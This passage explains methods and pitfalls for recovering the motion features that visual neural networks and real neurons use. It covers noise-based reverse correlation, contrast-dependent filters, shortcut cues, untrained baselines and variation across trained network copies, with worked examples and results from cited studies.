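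Suppose that the unit responds only when its linear response exceeds 5σ. On the video, this threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, so the unit responds to about 16% of clips if the brightness of the surfaces is Gaussian. In noise, the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, and the unit responds to about one in 3.5 million clips. An experimenter who showed a million noise clips would have a 75% chance of seeing no response. Some of the 432 FlowNetS units that did not respond to drifting gratings may have been silent for a similar reason.

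If the clips have 2,048 inputs and the response grows linearly above the threshold, showing more noise takes about 4.5 billion clips to reach a match of 0.95 with the true filter, and only about 1,300 of them produce a response. Doubling the contrast is far more effective because it lowers the threshold to 2.5 standard deviations, which one clip in 161 exceeds. But pixels can't be darker than black or lighter than white, so the experimenter may not be able to raise the contrast that far.

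### A filter that changes with contrast

A silent unit at least warns the experimenter that something is wrong. A unit can also respond well to noise and yield a clean, repeatable filter that describes its behavior on video badly. Consider

F(s) = k₁ · s + 0.1(k₂ · s)³,

where k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular filters of length 1. Let k₁ be tilted for rightward motion and k₂ for leftward motion. The gradient of F is k₁ + 0.3(k₂ · s)² k₂. In Gaussian white noise of variance σ², the squared term averages σ², so reverse correlation returns the direction

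k₁ + 0.3σ² k₂.

| Noise level σ | Recovered direction | Match with k₁ (rightward) | Match with k₂ (leftward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k₁ + 0.3k₂ | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 1.83 | k₁ + k₂ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | k₁ + 2.7k₂ | 0.35 | 0.94 |

At σ = 1, the experimenter would report a detector of rightward motion, and at σ = 3 a detector of leftward motion. In between, the two filters have equal weight and add up to flickering stripes with no direction. Each answer is correct for the inputs that produced it. Collecting more clips at one contrast would only make the experimenter more confident in one answer.

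The filter recovered at σ = 1 predicts responses to new noise at the same contrast with a correlation of 0.97. At σ = 3 the correlation drops to 0.48. The best linear filter for that contrast would reach 0.79, so part of the drop comes from using the wrong filter and part from the cubic term, which no linear filter can reproduce.

Noise with the same pixel contrast as a video may still give the wrong answer for that video. The answer depends on how much the output of k₂ varies, and moving surfaces can make a filter's output vary several times as much as noise of the same contrast does. If the pixels of a video have a standard deviation of 1 but the output of k₂ has a standard deviation of 3, the average gradient over the video is k₁ + 2.7k₂, which is the answer that high-contrast noise gives.

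### Recordings from visual cortex and retina

Physiologists have met the same problem in real cells. Baudot, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, recorded the membrane potential of V1 neurons in anaesthetised cats. This potential varies even when a cell fires no spikes. They showed the cats full-screen movies with equal mean brightness and contrast. One was a drifting grating, and another was dense noise of black and white squares. In two others, the same grating or a photograph of a cat in a flower field moved as it would on the retina during eye movements, with large jumps separated by slow drifts.

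The researchers fitted a first-order kernel, the filter of a purely linear model, to responses to the dense noise. They then used the kernel to predict responses to each movie, including noise not used for fitting. The table gives averages for nine cells.

| Movie | Correlation of predicted and recorded response | Share of the repeatable response explained by the linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
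| Drifting grating | 0.77 | 81% |
| New dense noise | 0.63 | 38% |
| Grating with eye movements | 0.36 | 16% |
| Photograph with eye movements | 0.35 | 11% |

Unreliable cells can't explain the low correlations, because responses to the two movies with eye movements were more repeatable than responses to the other two. Natural content can't be the whole explanation either. Only the motion is natural in the grating with eye movements, yet the kernel predicted responses to it about as badly as responses to the photograph. A motion probe with natural-looking texture may therefore still mislead if the texture moves unnaturally.

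Dense noise was also poor at making the cells fire. It has relatively little power below 10 Hz, and in many neurons the membrane potential seldom reached the firing threshold. This is a milder form of the problem with the unit that noise almost never activates.

Because Baudot and colleagues did not fit a second kernel to the moving photograph, their correlations can't show how much of the failure came from a kernel that changes with the stimulus and how much from behavior that no linear kernel could capture. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* compares filters fitted to each kind of stimulus, using linear-nonlinear models of the marmoset cells that carry the eye's output to the brain. Models fitted to white noise predicted responses to natural movies less accurately than models fitted to natural movies, and the reverse was also true.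 Under natural movies, every cell type had a stronger surround, the outer zone of the filter where light has the opposite effect to light at the centre.

*Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina* (Simmons, Prentice and colleagues, 2013) found similar changes in the guinea pig retina. When a stimulus was correlated in both space and time, the cells' filters became faster and tended to have stronger surrounds. A model with fixed filters predicted too much correlation between the spikes of different cells, while one whose filters and sensitivity changed with the stimulus matched the recordings.

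Only some of this evidence applies to networks. After minutes of one kind of stimulus, a living cell can adapt by changing how it processes later stimuli, but a feedforward network with fixed weights can't. Its recovered filter changes only when the average covers different inputs, as in the cubic example. Recurrent networks are closer to living cells, because earlier frames can change how they respond to later ones.

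### Models that generalise from natural video

Artificial stimuli could still be good probes if training on natural video builds mechanisms that also respond to them. There is good evidence for this in Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*. They analysed a three-layer network that had learned to predict the responses of salamander retinal cells to natural movies. Its training included no artificial stimuli, yet it reproduced four effects that physiologists had discovered with them:

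- When one flash is missing from a regular series, the cells fire a burst at about the time they would have responded to it.
- Stronger stimuli produce earlier responses.
- A moving bar that suddenly reverses produces a large response.
- The population's response to a steadily moving bar is shifted forward, which compensates for delays in the retina.

The network generalised to eight classes of artificial stimuli, and Tanaka and colleagues suggest that these stimuli engage the same mechanisms as natural vision. But physiologists have used these stimuli for decades because they reveal something about the retina, so the result may not extend to an arbitrary probe. Even a well-chosen stimulus can miss part of a mechanism. The response to a missing flash depended on three of the network's channels, and one of them was active only when the flashes came rapidly, so an experimenter who used only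 slow flashes would not have found it.

*The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* reports a similar result for retinal input to a midbrain area. A model trained only on natural movies reproduced the known responses to moving bars and to chirps (flickers of changing frequency).

Models of the cortex trained on natural video seem to predict responses to artificial stimuli better when they have more training data. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, note that such models have tended to predict responses to synthetic stimuli poorly. They trained their own model on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural video. They then froze the model's core and fitted the remaining parts to new mice, again using only natural video. With 16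 minutes of data per mouse, the model predicted responses to drifting striped patches with a median normalised correlation above 0.55. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data to match this. The shared core also improved predictions for flashing dots, directional noise and random moving dots.

These models learned from natural video and then predicted responses to artificial stimuli. A probing experiment uses responses to artificial stimuli to infer how a network processes natural video, which is harder because the network may contain several motion mechanisms. If it responds correctly to a grating through just one of them, the experimenter learns nothing about the others from that response.

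### Checking a probe against natural video

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025), in *Manifolds and Modules*, probed Wang and colleagues' model with drifting gratings and with flowing fields of dots and lines. To check that these stimuli drove the model normally, they also recorded its responses to 100 seconds of natural video. The sizes of the activations were similar in every layer they examined. (They describe the model's training videos as both artificial and natural, while Wang and colleagues report training on natural video alone.)

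Bertram and colleagues also compared the direction selectivity of the model's outputs, this time with pink noise, which has more power at low frequencies than white noise does. The two distributions were similar. This check did not include natural video, so it doesn't show whether the outputs are equally selective there.

Similar activation sizes are fairly weak evidence that a probe is suitable, because two stimuli can drive a unit equally hard through different filters. This model's encoder also contained a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus. Bertram and colleagues traced them to padding, the extra values that a convolutional network places around the edges of its maps. Units like these would make activation sizes look similar for almost any two sets of stimuli.

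In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) tested eight models of mouse V1 with random moving dots. All eight had learned to predict neural activity from video recorded in freely moving mice, but each had a different visual encoder. The researchers froze the models and trained linear decoders to read the direction of the dots from the recurrent units. In the decoders' training clips, 63% to 95% of the dots moved together, while the test clips ranged from 0% to 95%. Averaged over the test range, accuracy was between 50.5% and 56.2%, where chance is 50%.

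Lima and colleagues don't report separate scores for clips inside and outside the decoders' training range. The average must understate how well the models did on coherent dots, because no decoder can beat chance when the dots share no direction. If the best model's entire advantage came from the training range, its accuracy there would have been about 68%. Most of the models would still have been close to chance.

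The low scores could mean that the dots were too unfamiliar, or that the models carry little information about direction in general. The visual encoder converts each frame separately into 108 numbers before the recurrent stage can compare frames, and this step may lose small displacements of the dots. As with the appearance-free clips, the test alone can't separate the explanations, but decoding the direction of ordinary moving objects from the same units would help.

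In a second test, decoders learned to classify the orientation of still gratings, and the researchers then tested them on gratings chosen to differ in spatial frequency and in their ranges of contrast, blur and noise. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 78%, where chance is 12.5%. Two models that predicted V1 activity almost equally well (correlations of 0.527 and 0.533) scored 78% and 61%. Networks that do equally well on natural video can therefore differ on a probe, and the difference may have no effect on how they process video.

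### Matching contrast and spectrum

One remedy is to give the noise the same contrast and power spectrum as the training video. The experimenter measures the video's power at each combination of spatial and temporal frequency, then filters Gaussian noise to match. The filtered noise is still Gaussian, so the average, once corrected for the noise's correlations, still estimates the average gradient.

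This remedy fixes the problem in both worked examples. If the video has the same statistics everywhere in the frame, its spectrum determines the variance of any linear filter's output, so that variance is the same on the matched noise as on the video. The unit with the high threshold would respond to about 16% of the noise clips. For the cubic function, probing with the matched noise would give exactly the average gradient over the video, because that gradient depends only on the variance of k₂'s output. Other functions also depend on higher-order statistics, so for them the agreement would be only approximate.

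Recordings by Baudot and colleagues give some support for relying on the spectrum. For 11 cells, they scrambled the phases of the photograph, the eye movements, or both, which keeps the power spectrum but destroys structure such as edges. The cells' responses stayed about as reliable and sparse as before. With so few cells, the researchers don't rule out a difference, and they did not test whether the kernels stayed the same.

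The main drawback of natural video is poor resolution of fine detail. The power of natural images falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, so it is about a hundred times lower at ten times the frequency. Estimating the filter equally well there takes about a hundred times as many clips. A related problem appears in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, where smoothing away fine detail made little difference to how well a model predicted the cells' responses to natural movies, but did matter with white noise. The scale at which the cells combine their inputs was therefore hard to detect with natural movies. White noise is better for finding such structure, even if the structure has little effect on responses to ordinary video.

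### Adding noise to natural clips

The experimenter can also keep the natural clips and add weak noise to them. Let v be a natural clip and ε white Gaussian noise of variance τ². Applying the average-gradient formula to the noise alone gives

E[ε F(v + ε)] = τ² E[∇F(v + ε)].

The clip v can have any statistics, since only the noise has to be Gaussian. The result describes how the network responds to small changes around that clip. For the cubic function with τ = 0.5, the result is k₁ + 0.075k₂ around a clip that doesn't drive k₂, and about k₁ + 2.8k₂ around a clip on which the output of k₂ is 3. The network's behavior can therefore differ greatly between the neighborhoods of different clips, and an average over all clips would hide this.

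A separate estimate for every clip takes many queries. Pooling the clips takes fewer, but then the differences in response between clips add to the error. If these differences are ten times as large as the changes the noise causes, the experimenter needs about a hundred times as many clips. Recording the response to each clip without noise and subtracting it avoids most of this increase, but takes one extra query per clip.

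The noise must be strong enough to sometimes change the answer of a network that returns only a label, but weak enough that the clips still resemble natural video. Even weak white noise contains fine patterns that hardly occur in natural video, so the recovered filter may have large weights on patterns that rarely affect the network in practice.

### Natural clips without added noise

Natural clips can also serve as the random stimuli, but correcting for the correlations between their pixels can leave the bias that Paninski warned of. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a) and ignores a second input, b. In the video, a is Gaussian with variance 1, and b = a² − 1, so b is bright whenever a is very light or very dark. The light and dark cases cancel, so a and b have zero correlation and the correction can't separate them. The corrected average gives a weight of 0.5 to a and 0.2 to b, although the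 weight for b should be 0.

Simmons and colleagues handled correlated stimuli by fitting the filter and the nonlinear function together. They used maximum likelihood, choosing the model that made the recorded responses most probable. In the example, this would correctly give b a weight of zero if the model included a rectifier. A model with the wrong nonlinear function could still be biased.

Even with this method, they found it hard to estimate filters reliably from natural movies, which have strong correlations, many dark pixels and a few very bright ones. They instead measured filters with a simpler stimulus that had only two brightness levels and short-range correlations. They also shuffled the pixels of natural movies in space and time, which removes the correlations but keeps the distribution of brightness. The same control would be useful with a network. If the filter changes between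 white noise and shuffled video of the same overall contrast, the change is due to the distribution of brightness. If it changes only when the pixels are in their original order, the change is due to the video's structure in space and time.

### Tailored noise

For classification images, the experimenter can tailor the noise to the images that the observer has to tell apart. Duwell, Gurariy and Greenberg (2024) found in simulations that noise worked most efficiently when its features resembled those of the images (*Optimal Noise Choice for Reverse Correlation Experiments Depends on the Base Image*). Duwell and Greenberg (2025) then built noise from samples of the images (*Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation*). Their simulated observers judged the tilt of striped patches or whether a face was smiling. Tailored noise gave interpretable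 classification images within 1,000 trials, while such experiments usually need 5,000 to 10,000.

Like the digit-like noise that Borji and Lin used, this noise reduces the number of samples needed by limiting which patterns can appear, so the method can't discover a feature that the noise leaves out. Duwell and Greenberg found that the noise's spatial frequencies affected which features stood out. Both studies are conference abstracts about still images. With video, noise sampled from a forward-facing car camera would contain mostly expanding motion, so it would be poorly suited to finding a unit that responds to contraction. A shuffle test would show how much apparent structure comes from the noise alone.

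### Checking the range of each unit

Experimenters can check any set of artificial stimuli by also recording each unit's responses to natural video and comparing the two sets of responses. Useful measures are the unit's mean response, how much its responses vary, and how often it responds at all. Comparing individual units is more informative than comparing whole layers, where a few very active units can dominate. The check takes little extra effort, but it requires access to internal units, and these measures can match even when the unit is responding to different features. For example, a unit that adds the rectified outputs of a leftward and a rightward filter could cover the same range of responses on clips with only leftward motion as on clips with only rightward motion.

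### When should the recovered feature carry over?

A feature recovered with artificial stimuli should carry over to natural video if the following conditions hold. If any fails, the experimenter can still report the feature, but only for the kind of stimulus used to find it.

1. The probe clips have the same resolution, frame rate and length as the training video, and go through the same preprocessing.
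2. The unit responds to a fair share of the probe clips, and its responses cover about the same range as on natural video.
3. The probe has enough power at the spatial frequencies, speeds and directions where competing features would lie, as well as where the recovered feature lies.
4. The filter keeps its shape when the experimenter halves or doubles the contrast, and when noise with the video's spectrum replaces white noise.
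5. Weak noise around natural clips gives a similar filter for most clips, including clips with different scenes and speeds.
6. A model fitted only to the probe responses predicts responses to new natural clips about as well as a model of the same form fitted to natural clips. In the cubic example, the filter from low-contrast noise would fail this test at high contrast.

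## How can one check that a recovered feature is the one the network uses?

A feature recovered with artificial stimuli can carry over to natural video without being the one that determines the network's answer. The analysis may have distorted it, or the network may use another feature that appears alongside it in every clip. Even a correctly recovered feature may exist in only one trained copy of the network. Five checks can expose these problems. Most involve building or training networks, so they are mainly available to researchers studying an architecture, not to outsiders testing a finished product.

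### Planting a known feature

No one knows in advance which feature an ordinary trained network uses. To test the method, an experimenter can build a system around a known feature, run the whole analysis on it, and check whether the result matches that feature. Borji and Lin did this when they relabelled digits with a cross in the corner, and reverse correlation found the cross.

In *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network*, Ukita, Yoshida and Ohki (2019) built known striped filters into 110 simulated cells that responded to 2,200 natural images. The 30 simple cells had one filter each. The 70 complex cells each had two filters that differed in phase, so their responses depended little on the exact position of the stripes. For each of the other 10 cells, the output was the largest among those of 36 rotated filters, which made the cell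 tolerant to rotation.

To recover the filters, the researchers trained a separate convolutional network to predict each cell's responses, then searched for the image that produced the strongest predicted response. They repeated the search 100 times for each simple or complex cell and 1,000 times for each rotation-tolerant cell, because separate searches can stop at different local maxima. The approach suits black-box probing because it needs gradients only from the substitute network, not from the system under test.

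The recovered images had nearly the same orientations as the filters built into the simple and complex cells (a correlation of 0.92). Repeated searches gave shifted stripes for complex cells and rotated stripes for rotation-tolerant cells. A linear estimate worked for an example simple cell but gave no clear light and dark regions for an example complex cell. Using white noise instead of natural images barely changed the recovered images.

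These results leave out cells that the substitute predicted poorly, with a correlation of 0.3 or less between predicted and actual responses. This rule removed 11 of the simple cells, 23 of the complex cells and one rotation-tolerant cell. An experimenter can apply the same rule to real units, but should expect it to exclude about a third of them. The score for the rotation-tolerant cells counted only the best match to each planted filter among 1,000 images, so it could stay high even if many of the images resembled no filter. The test also used still images, so it doesn't show how well the method would recover a moving feature.

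A planted answer can also be a whole architecture. Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they predict brain recordings, and treat a high score as evidence that the brain works similarly. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this inference in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with an image network of known architecture. They then scored six candidate networks, one of which had the same architecture.

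With linear regression, the right architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several others. The best match for one layer of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, was the recurrent network CORnet-S. An experimenter who relied on this score would have inferred feedback that did not exist. With centered kernel alignment, a score that compares which images two networks treat as similar, the right architecture scored highest every time, though sometimes by a small margin.

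The conditions were favourable because the responses contained no noise and the correct architecture was among the candidates. In a harder test, Han and colleagues left out the exact architecture and asked only whether a network used convolution or attention, the core operation of transformers, by comparing 12 convolutional candidates with 14 transformers. When the target was the convolutional network ResNet34, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly for seven layers with centered kernel alignment and six with regression.

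Images of texture and noise separated the architectures less well than photographs or rendered objects did. But the researchers used only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of every other kind, which may explain part of the difference.

AlexNet, an early image classifier, predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex at least as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. Since a network with the same architecture scored no higher, a high score is weak evidence that the brain shares AlexNet's mechanism. The same caution applies to the scores of DorsalNet and MotionNet against neurons in motion areas. Han and colleagues suggest designing stimuli that distinguish between architectures, for example by testing whether distant parts of an image interact.

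Experimenters should test a motion probe on systems with known, planted mechanisms, including those they hope to rule out. If the method reports direction selectivity in a pure flicker detector, which has none, then finding it in a correlator is little evidence that the method works.

### Predicting responses to a new kind of stimulus

Ukita and colleagues measured how well the substitute predicted responses to images it wasn't trained on. This test detects a model that has only fitted chance patterns in its training data, but not one that is right for one kind of stimulus and wrong for another.

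Take a unit that computes the rightward energy E_right, which equals 4 + 2y when every input is black (−1) or white (+1), where y is the output of the correlator. The model 4 + 2y therefore predicts the responses to all 16 such clips perfectly. No further clip of this kind could reveal an error, but clips that contain grey (0) do:

| Clip | Actual response | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| Any black-and-white clip | 4 + 2y | 4 + 2y |
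| Light spot steps right | 4 | 6 |
| Light spot steps left | 0 | 2 |
| Light spot stays still | 2 | 4 |
| Grey screen | 0 | 4 |

The error equals the number of grey inputs, because the 4 is the sum of the four squared inputs and a grey input adds 0 to that sum instead of 1. Since the error is the same for all three clips with a spot, the predicted and actual responses to those clips have a correlation of 1. To detect the error, the experimenter has to compare the values themselves or include clips with different amounts of grey.

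Joukes and colleagues ran this kind of check on their recurrent motion network. The filter models, which had been fitted to noise, fell well short of the full network when tested on moving patterns.

The new stimuli should be ones for which rival explanations predict different responses. It also helps to write the prediction down before running the test, so that the explanation can't change to fit the result.

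### Removing the cue

Both of these checks can miss a shortcut in the training data, because new test clips often come from the same source as the training clips and contain the same shortcut.

*Analysis of Video Feature Learning in Two-Stream CNNs* (Breier and Onken, 2019) reports such a case in a network that classified the swimming movements of zebrafish larvae as either aimed at prey or spontaneous. The data were 1,214 short clips, filmed at 300 frames per second. Agarose, a gel, held each fish's head still while its tail moved. One stream of the network received a single frame, and the other received 85 frames of optical flow. The researchers had already cropped out the fish's eyes because the eyes would have revealed the type of movement.

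Breier and Onken computed relevance maps to find out which parts of the video the network relied on. These maps trace the network's output back through its layers and score each input pixel by its contribution to that output. The maps highlighted the tail, as expected. But for many clips the network labelled spontaneous, they mainly highlighted movement in the top left corner of the frame.

The movement came from the gel, which shifted during spontaneous movements but not during those aimed at prey. People could not see this shifting in the videos. Breier and Onken suspect that the original experimenters had tapped the dish to make the fish swim. Breier and Onken covered both left-hand corners of every frame, about 22% of the picture, with white squares and retrained the network.

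| | Both streams | Optical flow only | Single frame only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network with the gel visible | 96.69% | 96.60% | 81.38% |
| Best network with the gel covered | 96.32% | 95.81% | 82.13% |

After retraining, the relevance maps highlighted only the tail, and overall accuracy was just 0.37 percentage points lower. The network still outperformed an older classifier that used five hand-chosen tail features and scored 90.2%. High accuracy on the test clips had not revealed the problem, even though those clips came from separate recordings.

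Retraining allowed the second network to learn more from the tail, so the small drop doesn't mean that the first network hardly used the gel. To measure how much the first network relied on the gel, an experimenter would have to keep that network's weights fixed and change only the gel's movement. They could, for example, paste the corners of a spontaneous clip into a clip of a fish attacking prey. If the label changed, the network must have relied on the corners.

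Relevance maps are computed from the weights, so they require internal access. With black-box access, covering one part of the frame at a time might have found the same cue. Nine squares of 85 × 85 pixels cover almost the whole frame, so this would take nine extra queries per clip. A covered patch has no optical flow, just like a patch where nothing moved, so it should be a fairly ordinary input for the stream that relied on the gel.

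Breier and Onken conclude that the network's remaining feature is the steadiness of the front part of the tail. The maps support the location, but the network could be responding to many other properties of the movement there. Clips in which only the steadiness varies would test the conclusion directly.

### Comparing with simple baselines

Training isn't the only possible reason for a unit to respond to a feature. Direction selectivity, for example, can arise by chance. Suppose an untrained unit has random Gaussian weights and sets negative totals to zero. When a grating drifts past, its linear response swings above and below zero with some amplitude, and its average output is proportional to that amplitude. For rightward and leftward gratings, the squared amplitudes are roughly independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The chance that one is more than nine times the other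 is

2 / (1 + 9) = 0.2.

In a fifth of such units, one direction therefore produces more than three times the response of the other, a direction selectivity index above 0.5. The share is higher if the experimenter picks the best of many gratings for each unit. A trained network with a similar share of selective units may therefore not have learned anything about motion. Running the same sweep on an untrained copy would show what share to expect by chance.

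Niimi (2026), in *The (Butter)fly Dream*, tested whether a trained network's responses carry information about disturbances in a video that it was never trained to detect. The study compared 50 trained copies of a model of the fly's visual system with two baselines. The model has the same number of model neurons as FlyNet and also learned to estimate optical flow.

Each clip began with five real frames from the animated film *Sintel*. The next 14 frames were real, rearranged, or generated by a video program. A classifier then had to distinguish the real clips from the others using statistics of each cell type's responses, such as their average and how much they changed from step to step. One baseline used responses from the same network before training. The other used the same statistics computed from the clips' brightness, without any network.

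Each score below is the probability that the classifier rates a random altered clip as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Altered frames | Trained network | Untrained network | Brightness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of neighbouring frames swapped | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Seven pairs swapped | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Generated frames that flicker too much | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
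| Generated frames that are too smooth | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Nearly frozen frames | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Without the baselines, all five scores in the first column would look like evidence of learning. The score for one swapped pair does support that conclusion, because the swap leaves every frame intact and both baselines are close to chance. The score for nearly frozen frames doesn't, because the untrained network does about as well. Training improved the score for smooth frames, but brightness alone was enough to identify them. Brightness also scored higher than the trained network (0.98 against 0.93) on strong slow motion, in which 11 of the 14 frames repeated the one before.

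The effect of training depends on how the experimenter reads the responses. The table uses the average over all cells of each type. When Niimi used only the central cell of each type, the untrained network's score for the flickering frames rose from 0.58 to 0.86, while the trained networks still scored about 0.95. The untrained network evidently responded to the flicker, but averaging over cells hid most of the information.

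The untrained baseline is also narrow, because its five versions differ only in one starting constant per cell type, and different starting weights might do better. The experiment does not measure direction selectivity, since none of the statistics changes if a series of responses is reversed. Niimi also did not compare the fly model with a motion energy model or an ordinary video network, so the results can't show that the fly's wiring is responsible.

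### Testing several trained copies

The 50 trained copies scored similarly in Niimi's test, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04 for the generated clips. Dhawan tested the same copies in *FlyHack*, a preprint, and found much larger differences. All 50 have connections based on the connectome, the map of the fly's neural wiring, and differ only in their trained parameters. For comparison, Dhawan trained 15 convolutional networks on the same task, five at each of three sizes from 8,161 to 988,418 parameters.

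One test used reverse-phi gratings with alternate stripes kept grey. The pattern moved the same distance at each step, and only the time between steps changed with speed, so every speed used the same sequence of images. A network counted as reversing if it passed a control test with ordinary gratings and then signalled roughly the opposite direction for at least three of the four directions of reverse-phi motion.

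| Networks that reversed | 197°/s | 99°/s | 66°/s | 39°/s | 20°/s | 8°/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly networks, 30° period (of 50) | 14 | 46 | 25 | 32 | 37 | 20 |
| Convolutional networks, 30° period (of 15) | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Fly networks, 90° period (of 50) | 3 | 32 | 37 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| Convolutional networks, 90° period (of 15) | 0 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

At a period of 30 degrees and a speed of 66 degrees per second, exactly half of the copies of the fly network reversed, so researchers with a single copy would have been equally likely to report a reversal or none. At 99 degrees per second, nearly all the copies reversed. Dhawan doesn't explain the difference. Inability to detect motion can't explain it, because 49 of the 50 copies passed the control at both speeds. The counts at the slowest speed are harder to interpret, because only 13 copies passed the control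 there with the wider stripes.

Convolutional networks also reversed, so a reversal does not identify the fly's wiring. It doesn't identify a correlator either, because a tracker could follow the backward match that these gratings still contain.

A second test used a stationary sawtooth pattern, in which brightness rises gradually and then drops sharply, over and over. Real flies that see this pattern turn towards the lighter end of the gradual slope. The response is much weaker when experimenters silence the T4 and T5 motion cells.

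Before running the test, Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 fly networks would signal motion in the direction flies turn, with a response at least 10% as strong as their response to a moving grating. The direction also had to flip when the pattern was reversed. The prediction failed. Three networks met the criterion for each version of the pattern, but none met it for both, and the median response was only 2% to 3% of that to a moving grating. None of the convolutional networks met the criterion either.

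Training to estimate optical flow may have suppressed responses to still pictures, since the correct flow for them is zero, but Dhawan did not test this. The display's brightness also did not exactly match that in the fly experiments. Whatever the cause, a network that estimates motion well and has a fly's wiring can still lack a response that depends on motion cells in the fly.

Dhawan then silenced the model T4 and T5 cells in each copy to test whether the copies depend on these cells in the same way. Black-box results might seem to predict this, but testing it requires internal access. Each copy's score is the number of drifting gratings, out of eight, for which its estimated motion stayed close to that of the intact network.

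| Gratings preserved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 18 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The prediction was that silencing T4 and T5, the cells that supposedly detect motion, would leave every copy of the network preserving at most two of the eight gratings. This held for 40 of the 50 copies, but two copies still preserved six. Part of the damage in the other copies may come from the decoder that turns cell responses into optical flow, because it reads 34 cell types and silencing T4 and T5 removes eight of them. The experiment therefore can't distinguish cells that compute motion from cells that only pass it on.

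The intact copies also differed in how closely they resembled real flies. T4 and T5 each have four subtypes, each preferring a different direction. Across the 50 copies, a model subtype's preferred direction was within 45 degrees of the real one in 190 of 400 cases (48%), compared with 100 expected by chance. For the ten copies with the lowest recorded task error, the figure was 51 of 80 (64%) when Dhawan tested them with moving edges, so picking the copy that performs best might seem a reasonable way to find the right mechanism.

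Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, found that this selection is unreliable. They retrained sets of networks under nominally identical conditions and grouped them by their solutions. Task performance was similar across the networks, but the group with the lowest error did not consistently have the tuning measured in flies. Small changes in performance could also change which group ranked first.

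How many copies are enough depends on how much variation the researcher wants to rule out. If n independently trained copies all show a feature, the 95% upper limit on the share of copies that lack it is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If five tested copies of a network all give the same result, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of copies that behave differently is 45%. With 50 matching copies, the limit is 6%. It applies only to copies trained in the same way, because a new training set or architecture could change the result for all of them.

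### Why agreement does not fix the mechanism

Passing more tests makes an explanation more credible, but no finite set of stimuli can prove that it is the only one. Let F(s) be a network's response to clip s, and let s₁ to sₙ be the probe clips. The function

G(s) = F(s) + (s − s₁)² (s − s₂)² … (s − sₙ)²,

where each bracket squared is the squared distance between two clips, gives the same response as F to every probe clip because one of the factors is then zero. It gives a different response to every other clip. Adding probe clips only adds factors to the product.

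G is an implausible model of a network, but to reject it the experimenter has to assume something beyond the responses, such as that the network's output changes smoothly between similar clips or that the network combines only a few filters. A less contrived model can also fit the responses and be wrong. When the energy unit was probed with black and white, the model 4 + 2y matched it on all 16 clips and was simpler than the unit's actual computation.

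Even complete knowledge of a network's responses would not show which mechanism produces them. The correlator and the opponent energy detector have equivalent outputs but compute them differently, and removing part of each would reveal the difference. For a spot that stays at a, the correlator without its leftward product outputs a₁b₂ = 0, while the energy detector without its leftward half outputs E_right = 2.

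One reply is that, for many uses, a description is correct if it predicts the network's responses to the stimuli that matter, whichever circuit produces them. For example, the misleading texture that Garcia-Duran and colleagues designed with a simple correlator would have been just as useful if FlyNet computed its motion signal another way. Han and colleagues likewise accept that networks that predict neural responses well are valuable for applications, even if their architecture is wrong.

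The reply holds for claims about the network's responses, but not for predictions of what will happen after someone changes the network itself, for example by pruning units or retraining it on new footage. When Dhawan silenced the same cells in 50 copies trained for the same task, 18 copies preserved none of the eight gratings and two preserved six. The copies that depended strongly on those cells did not differ detectably from the others in task error or in accuracy on ordinary gratings.
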